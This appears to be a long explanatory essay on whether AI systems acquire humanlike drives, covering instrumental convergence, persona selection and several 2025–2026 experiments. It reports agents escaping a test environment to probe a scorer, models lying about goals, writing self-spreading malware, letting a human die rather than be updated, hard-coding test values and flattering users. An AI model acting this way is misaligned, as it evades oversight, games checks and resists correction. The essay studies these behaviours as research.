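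A machine's time horizon also matters a great deal. Suppose the chess robot wins ten games a day and its owner plans to unplug it tonight. It loses nothing if its goal covers only today's games, but about 36,500 wins if its goal covers the next ten years. Two robots that differ in this way could be equally intelligent and place the same value on winning at chess.

The far-sighted robot is only partly modelled on humans. Humans get bored, feel satisfied and change their minds, and the robot does not. The idea draws on economics, since Omohundro expects self-improving machines to represent their goals as "economic utility functions" and to approximate rational economic behaviour. Chiang's suspicion that the robot resembles a company therefore has some basis. But the argument is about what such a machine would do if somebody built one, and it could be sound wherever the idea came from. Companies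 also have a reason to build something like it, because a customer who gives a machine a month's work wants it to keep working for the whole month.

### The sceptics in 2025 and 2026

In the 2019 exchange, LeCun said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained a system towards an objective in advance and it then did its task without considering the objective again. This is less reassuring now that companies use AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In a September 2026 interview, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, Mounk describes how agents escaped from a closed test environment and searched the internet for help with the test, while coordinating with each other. This was the Hugging Face incident, named after the company whose systems the agents broke into.

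In Mounk's account, the agents wanted to do well on the test, and internet access was useful for that. Nothing in the account suggests a lust for domination, so the incident fits the instrumental argument better than the story Pinker and LeCun attacked. The incident doesn't show that the agents cared about anything beyond the test or would have fought to stay switched on.

Jerry Kaplan, the AI expert Mounk was interviewing, calls AI's threat to humanity "a made-up risk" that exists mainly because of science fiction, and likens it to the possibility that aliens might land tomorrow. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* also says that people know the story because it is a persistent trope of science fiction. That probably explains why the fear feels familiar, but it doesn't answer Russell, whose robot is hard to turn off but otherwise unlike the Terminator.

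After Alexander challenged him to a public debate, Pinker declined and instead published an open letter in Quillette in September 2026. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report, he still says that scenarios like the paperclip maximiser confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, would want control only as a means of making them, so Pinker's description of the mistake doesn't fit it. Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* had already complained that he seemed unfamiliar with instrumental convergence.

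They were a little unfair to Pinker, whose 2015 essay does mention an AI that might commandeer energy at the expense of human safety. But he treats this as a goal that somebody programmed into the machine, whereas Omohundro argues that nobody would have to program it in. Pinker responded to the worry by saying that AI was progressing slowly and engineers would take care. In 2026 he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and hadn't expected companies to release their products so recklessly. These admissions weaken his reason for trusting the safeguards, but not his argument about alpha males. He now takes unconstrained AI agents seriously as a risk, along with bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and wants independent oversight and human control.

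Pinker's letter also argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep increasing, and that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that "big" is ambiguous too, but a cruise ship is still bigger than a person. This part of their dispute is about what AI will be able to do, and either of them could be right about that but wrong about what goals it will have.

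LeCun seems not to have changed his view much. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI*, written while he was at Meta, reports that he thinks AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe out humanity.

### Six drives compared

The sceptics ask where a drive came from, while Omohundro and Bostrom ask what it would be useful for. The table covers both questions for six drives, assuming an AI that engineers built without copying a human.

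| Drive | What produced it in humans | Does an AI have that source? | Would it help with most goals anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lust | Ancestors who desired mates left more offspring | No, it doesn't mate | No |
| Anger | It deterred cheats and rivals | Not unless its training rewards something similar | No, though a threat to retaliate sometimes helps |
| Envy | Ancestors competed for mates, food and rank | Not unless its training rewards beating others | Rarely, outside contests |
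| Curiosity | Learning about their surroundings helped ancestors find food and avoid danger | Not by inheritance, but engineers can reward exploration | Yes, while the information is worth the cost |
| Self-preservation | Ancestors who avoided death left more offspring | No, unless versions that resist deletion get copied more | Yes, if the goal needs the AI's help in future |
| Acquiring resources | Food, shelter and tools helped ancestors survive and raise children | No | Yes for open-ended goals, but only a little for small tasks |

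The sceptics are right about lust, anger and envy. An AI of this kind has no source for them, and they would seldom help it, so a story in which it hates or envies us needs a special explanation. The sceptics go wrong when they extend this argument to self-preservation and the pursuit of resources. LeCun and Zador show that an AI needn't have a survival instinct and infer that it won't try to survive, but that doesn't follow, for the reason given in the last column of the table.

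An AI that preserved itself only as a means to a goal would also behave differently from a human. If the coffee robot learns that an identical robot will finish the job, it should let its owner turn it off, because the coffee will arrive anyway. A person with a competent replacement would still want to live. Someone who expects an AI to resist being turned off in every situation is therefore still anthropomorphising it, even if the AI would sometimes have good reason to resist.

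The table can't show how often an AI would have such a reason, which depends on how far ahead its goals reach, whether it can ever finish them, and whether its designers gave it stronger reasons to let people intervene. Gallow's milk deliverer and Omohundro's chess robot have the same answers in the third column but behave very differently. The third column also assumes that nobody copied a human, which might not hold for an AI that learned from human writing.

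## Whether the argument holds for language models trained on human writing

In his 2008 argument, Yudkowsky assumed a mind with no causal link to human psychology. Such a machine, built from scratch, would have no more reason to feel lust than the monster on the magazine cover. But today's most capable AI systems are language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model receives part of a document and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. An algorithm adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. In post-training, engineers train the model to answer people as a helpful assistant and reward it for solving problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Human writing is full of anger, ambition and the fear of death, so pre-training might pass on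 human drives. Post-training might weaken those drives or add ones that humans don't have.

An example shows why pre-training doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a character in a novel has just discovered a betrayal, and the next word is "furious". Training usually penalizes the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right word. A probability of 0.8 leads to a penalty of about 0.22, and a probability of 0.01 leads to about 4.6. Training therefore pushes the model to learn when people get angry. But the penalty depends only on the probability, so it is the same whether the model predicted the word through something like getting angry or through a completely different process.

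### The actress and the drunks

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone on Earth (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). Their prediction depends partly on the claim that such an AI would have strange preferences nobody intended.

On the book's website, *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?* argues that training on human writing wouldn't prevent this. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she doesn't get drunk. If somebody kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would keep her sober, because being drunk might make her confuse one customer with another. A language model also has to predict many different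 people, which they argue takes different machinery from being one person.

They apply the same reasoning to anger. Empathic inference, or using your own brain to predict someone else's, works between humans because their brains are alike. A language model doesn't start with anything like a human brain, so it can't use this method, and they don't expect it to learn about anger by first becoming angry. When it writes an angry reply, they regard the anger as a mask over something unknown. They think even a model trained only on humanity's kindest words would be performing.

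Drunkenness is a convenient example for the argument because it damages the skill the actress needs. Ambition and curiosity needn't damage it, so training wouldn't remove them for that reason. The actress also had a personality and plans of her own before she visited the bar. A language model starts as random numbers, with no motives to hide behind a role. Any motives it has later came from training, and the analogy doesn't show what they are.

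Yudkowsky and Soares's argument shows that predicting a drive isn't the same as having it. They don't rule out a machine with something like a human mental state, but they say that anyone who expects one needs a further argument. The difference between a drive and an imitation may matter less than they suggest, though. Suppose a model with access to a company's email predicts what a vengeful employee would send, and sends it. The model does this whether or not anything in it resembles a wish for revenge. The difference would show up later, because a model with a grudge would look for another opportunity after it stopped playing the employee, and a model that was only imitating one would not.

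### Evidence for alien preferences

The website offers some evidence in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals and tried to write self-spreading malware. In a scenario Anthropic invented, nine out of ten models chose to let a human die, or at least acted out the choice, rather than accept an update. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming problems, apologised when a user caught it, and cheated again. Grok praised Hitler, and ChatGPT flattered its users and encouraged some of them in their delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares say this is just what a theory of alien drives would predict.

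Some critics from the AI industry replied in November 2025 that all of this behaviour is human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They also complained that the book relies on parables, and that its theory explains every observation after the fact without predicting any. They argued that suspecting a friendly model of hiding alien motives is like suspecting a colleague who brings biscuits to the office of planning to poison everyone.

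The critics are right about most of the list. A wish to avoid replacement is one of the least alien motives a machine could have. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a model that learned from human writing to behave like a human much of the time, whatever its underlying drives. Suppose such a model would cheat on a hard test 30 per cent of the time whether its drives were humanlike or alien. Catching it cheating would then be no reason to favour either theory.

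The same page also describes behaviour that few humans would produce, which is better evidence. Two copies of a model talking to each other can drift into very strange gibberish. GPT-5 wrote bad prose that other models judged delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled *Minecraft* players into a small box, apparently to protect them. These cases suggest that the models differ from people in what they judge good or safe, but they are anecdotes, and some may be failures of skill.

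The comparison with the colleague is less convincing. People trust a colleague partly because they know a great deal about human beings, and they have no such experience of machines. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that companies trained the models to look friendly, which makes friendly behaviour weaker evidence of a friendly motive. It is still some evidence, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay on the book that he wrote shortly before he joined Anthropic. He says that anyone who learns from a model's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations should also learn from its good behaviour in them.

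Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that the preferences will be alien. Natural selection couldn't have given early humans the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. But a language model has concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before post-training begins, so training can use them to shape its motives. He grants that a model could understand honesty without caring about it. He also notes that when models have deceived people or resisted shutdown, they have mostly done so for reasons a human can follow, such as finishing a task.

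But he thinks it quite plausible, as the book argues, that current models would turn out to have strange motives if anyone really understood them, and he found some transcripts of their reasoning creepy. He objects mainly to the step from strange motives to human extinction. He argues that a machine that remade the world according to its own values would need almost exactly the right values, while one that followed instructions and refused to seize power could be odd in other ways. Image classifiers, he says, make mistakes no human would make but are still reliable enough to use. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to depend on a strange mind that is cleverer than we are.

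In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer finds Yudkowsky and Soares's book strongest where it argues that we couldn't survive a superintelligence that pursues long-term plans and doesn't specifically want us to live happily. The reviewer wishes they had done more to defend some of their other assumptions.

They have a second argument in case the preferences turn out to be partly human. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the website, imagines a superintelligence that cares about everything good except novelty. It could still produce a catastrophe, perhaps by giving everyone the same pleasant day forever. Whether an AI's drives are alien therefore matters less to their conclusion than the book suggests, since a superintelligence with mostly human drives could still be dangerous, as many human rulers have been.

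### Anthropomorphise the character, not the network

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), three researchers at Anthropic, take a different view of what training produces. *The Persona Selection Model* argues that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, people in novels and robots in films. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the character that the model presents, which they call the Assistant. On their account, a person talking to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the network is writing.

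Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story well, a language model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Readers can reasonably call David ambitious even though he is fictional. Marks and colleagues conclude that it can also be reasonable to anthropomorphise the Assistant, the character the model plays when it talks to users, even if it would be a mistake to anthropomorphise the network.

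This answers part of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection. They are right that being able to play everyone doesn't make a model any one person. But post-training rewards the model for playing the same character across conversations, and that character might have fairly stable motives.

Marks and colleagues give some evidence that the character is humanlike. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person and was wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie. The model may have picked up this habit from human writing, since engineers would have little apparent reason to reward an AI for claiming to wear clothes.

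Betley and colleagues published a more surprising result in 2025. They trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, such as that AIs should enslave humans. The persona view explains this easily. A programmer who secretly sabotages other people's work is probably a nasty person, so the training made the model play a nastier character. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

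Science fiction may have supplied some of the characters. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence revealing its secret goal, the model finished it with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's training rewarded an interest in paperclips. They think the model used a goal from stories about AIs because the sentence was about an AI. They cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2026), in which adding more descriptions of malign AIs to a model's pre-training text produced a more malign assistant. Adding descriptions of benign AIs had the opposite effect.

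This complicates the criticism of humanlike aliens and robots. Lem's robot Calder had no good reason to want to rule people, and Lem gave it that ambition because the plot needed a villain. But a language model could behave like Calder because it had learned from such stories. The writers would still have been wrong about what intelligence leads to, even though their stories had helped to produce a machine like the ones they described.

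### What might be behind the character

Marks and colleagues don't claim that the character explains everything a model does. They compare two extreme views. On the first, the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled creature from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*, which the pulp magazine *Astounding Stories* serialised in 1936. Such a network plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could one day stop pretending. On the second, the network is more like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

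They also describe an intermediate case, in which a company trains a model to keep people talking and the network learns to switch between characters until it finds one the user likes. None of the characters has to want to keep anybody talking, but the system as a whole would still behave as though it had that drive. The drive would come from the company's rewards, not from human writing.

They favour the character over the shoggoth mainly because training tends to reuse what is already there, as evolution turned the forelimbs of one ancestor into arms, wings and flippers. A pre-trained model can already simulate people who pursue goals, so adapting that ability is easier than developing a new kind of agent alongside it. They admit that this might change as companies do more post-training. Programs have learned to play chess and Go better than any human without seeing any human games, so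 training can teach a system to pursue a goal skilfully without imitating people. But they did not notice the persona view becoming less accurate during 2025, when companies greatly expanded post-training.

The persona view is also rather hard to refute. When a model behaves like a person, Marks and colleagues count this in the view's favour. When it ranks 9.11 above 9.9, or contradicts itself within three lines, they suggest that the network simulated a sensible character badly. This may well be right, but critics found a similar flexibility in the book. Marks and colleagues do at least accept that behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or character in the training text would count against their view.

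In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the result about insecure code minor good news, because it suggests that engineers who improve one kind of behaviour may improve others. But they say that a model that plays a villain after a little training and a saint after a little more is neither, and they want to know what drives the machinery that chooses the character. This is a reasonable question. The model that keeps people talking shows how the answer could be inhuman even if every character is human, though it doesn't follow that the machinery has goals of its own.

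### Aliens in human costumes

Carlsmith (2024) had taken a third position before the book appeared. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, he asks how people should treat a mind that may be thoroughly alien and may also be a fellow creature. He begins with the documentary *My Octopus Teacher*, in which a filmmaker visits an octopus every day until she reaches out and touches his hand. Carlsmith admires the filmmaker's gentleness towards an animal so unlike him, and recalls wanting to ask the early language model GPT-3, "what are you?"

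He also discusses *Grizzly Man*, a documentary about Timothy Treadwell, who loved bears and spent thirteen summers among them in Alaska. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. One of the men who cleaned up the site said that Treadwell had behaved as if the bears were people in bear costumes.

Carlsmith thinks AI will reverse this. The AIs "will be wearing human costumes", because companies train them to seem human and because an AI might benefit from seeming more human than it is. People who learned from *Star Trek* to see the human under the alien make-up would have to learn to see the alien under the human costume. A language model's costume is also much more convincing than make-up, since it includes humour, good manners and a detailed knowledge of what people like to hear.

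But Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that there is something beneath an AI's humanlike behavior that people should care about. He warns against dismissing a chatbot as "just" statistics, as if that settled what it is. He also thinks Treadwell was right to see the bears as fellow creatures, since they probably can suffer, but wrong to expect them to feel the same way about him. Whether an AI deserves kindness is therefore a separate question from whether it will be kind.

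The essay recommends an attitude and doesn't predict what an AI will want. It leaves open, for example, whether a model that says it is lonely has anything like loneliness. The business professor Ethan Mollick offers a more practical version. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that working with AI is easiest "if you think of it like an alien person". Mollick adds that he is only speaking metaphorically when he says an AI thinks or feels.

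Carlsmith thinks people should be gentle with AI because it might be a fellow creature. Marks and colleagues give a different reason. If the Assistant is a humanlike character, the network may predict that such a character would resent mistreatment, and then behave as a resentful person would. They therefore suggest treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

### Four experiments

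A drive should persist across situations and affect what an agent does even when the agent has no assigned role, while imitation should depend much more on the role. Few experiments clearly distinguish the two, but several from 2025 and 2026 help. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences or just repeat scattered opinions. They repeatedly asked models which of two possible states of the world they preferred, then checked whether a utility function could account for the answers. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes, so a model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. A model that chose at random would instead prefer C to A, or the reverse cycle, in a quarter of such sets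 of three, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. They found that more capable models were more consistent.

Some of the preferences were strange. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Few people would defend the first preference, and engineers probably didn't intend it. The second resembles self-interest, but the model gave up nothing by choosing that answer, and the questionnaire had no option for indifference. The study is good evidence that models have at least some stable preferences, but it doesn't show a humanlike drive or a clear imitation of one.

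In the second experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user says that a coin flip will decide the model's next task. The model will calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice if the coin lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the user reports the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent, or about 99 to 1 if other continuations are excluded.

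They repeated this with 50 versions of the message, using five tasks the model liked and five it disliked, and swapping heads and tails. Claude usually gave its preferred outcome a much higher probability. Before post-training, the same network gave each outcome a probability of about 50 per cent.

In this test the model was writing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so its preference wasn't confined to the Assistant role. The simplest version of the persona view doesn't easily explain this. The model can't simply have copied the preference from human writing, even though it resembles human wishful thinking, because the preference was missing before post-training, when the model had already learned from that writing. Post-training had taught the model to avoid harmful material, and it may have learned to steer away from any text likely to lead to such material. This is evidence of something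 like a standing motive, but not of one inherited from humans.

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control agents in a simulated world like Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. The agents used up energy and died when it ran out. They could gather more, share it, reproduce or attack each other, and nobody told them to stay alive. When food was plentiful, they reproduced and shared. When it was extremely scarce, agents run by the strongest models attacked others more than 80 per cent of the time. In another test, the agents had instructions to fetch treasure. All of them obeyed when the path was safe, but only 33 per cent did in the worst case, when the path led through deadly poison.

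Masumori and Ikegami suggest that pre-training gives models habits that favour survival, but the models could also be imitating such habits, which is the simplest explanation for now. An agent with little energy, a weaker neighbour and the prospect of death is familiar from stories, and a model trained on them can reproduce what such characters usually do. The refusal to fetch the treasure doesn't require a wish to live either. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also refuse if it expected the poison to kill it on the way, because it would have to survive to fetch the treasure. Researchers could test for imitation by running the same simulation with neutral words, so that an agent with no "credit" left became "inactive" instead of dying. If the attacks stopped, the models had probably been following the story.

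The fourth experiment examined a language model's activations, which Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, describes in an account of the study as the large set of intermediate numbers a model produces when it processes text. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found patterns in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions. One pattern appears with text that people would describe as desperate.

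They then tracked this pattern while the model worked on a programming task. After failing several times, the model cheated by writing in the values the tests checked for instead of solving the problem. The desperation pattern grew stronger in the steps just before the model cheated. To test whether the pattern caused the cheating, Sofroniew and colleagues changed its strength artificially. Strengthening it raised the rate of cheating from about 5 per cent to about 70 per cent, and the model hardly ever cheated when they suppressed it.

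This is the best evidence of the four for a humanlike motive, because changing the pattern changed what the model did. The actress's knowledge of drunkenness affects only her performance, but Claude's representation of desperation affected how it did its job. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that Claude is always performing, because its job is to act out what the Assistant would do. That may be true, but the performance would then work much as the emotion does in people, who also cut corners when they are desperate. The experiment doesn't show that the model feels anything, or that it has a standing drive, since the emotion it concerns comes and goes. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that models may naturally develop machinery that "emulates aspects of human psychology", which is about as far as the evidence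 goes. Anthropic makes and sells Claude, and other groups would need to repeat the work on other companies' models to show how general the result is.

### The agents that wanted to know the score

Researchers designed the situations in all of the experiments, but in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 the agents broke out of their test environment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, found that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

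The motive has parallels in the human writing that language models are trained on. Students ask what the examiners are looking for, and the classic hacker of fiction breaks into computers to see how they work. But a student who wants to understand the marking usually wants a good mark, and may be tired, bored or worried about what her parents will say. The finding doesn't require a model to have any of these other motives or feelings.

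Post-training offers a simpler explanation. Engineers give a model a vast number of tasks, and a program scores each attempt. A model that guesses correctly what the scorer rewards will tend to do better, so training can produce a strong interest in scorers without drawing on human curiosity. If that is what happened, the motive is humanlike only in outline, because it comes from a kind of training that science fiction's monsters never had and that humans have only in a much weaker form.

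A useful test would be whether such agents stay interested in a scorer when they have nothing to gain from it. If the interest were only a means to a higher score, it should disappear, while curiosity for its own sake would persist. But an interest that training had made habitual might also persist, so the test wouldn't fully separate a human drive from an artificial one.

### The premise that has to change

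The older argument began with the premise that human drives come from a particular evolutionary history, and language models give no reason to doubt it. They are also consistent with the premise that intelligence alone doesn't supply those drives, since any humanlike motives the models have could come from their training text and rewards rather than from intelligence.

The premise in between, that an AI doesn't have our evolutionary history, is still literally true. But it no longer excludes what it was supposed to exclude. In 2008 a reader could move from "no such history" to "no source for such drives", because nobody had a general method of giving a machine the products of that history without the history itself. Training on human writing may be such a method. The premise should therefore say something like this:

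*An AI doesn't have that history, but one trained on human writing has learned from creatures that do, and may have acquired patterns that work like their drives. Its further training may have strengthened, weakened or replaced them.*

People still shouldn't assume that an AI has human drives without some further reason, but training on human writing may now provide one. Bostrom thought human emotions were too complex to appear in a machine without deliberate effort, but learning to predict text might produce many of their components together. The desperation pattern in Claude suggests that it produces at least some of them, although nobody at Anthropic set out to build desperation.

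Training on human writing doesn't imply that a language model has every human drive either. Human writing contains a lot of lust, and a model can describe it, but a model has no body or mate, and companies mostly train their assistants not to express it. Fear of being switched off is more likely to affect what a model does, because it is common in stories about people and robots, and because surviving would help with many of the tasks that companies give their agents. Human writing and instrumental reasoning would then both lead a model to avoid being switched off, and an observer would find it hard to tell which was responsible.

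Comparing a model before and after post-training is one way to find out where a motive came from. A motive already present after pre-training probably comes from human writing, including writing about machines, while one that appears only later probably comes more from what the company rewarded. In the coin experiment, this comparison showed that one preference came from post-training.
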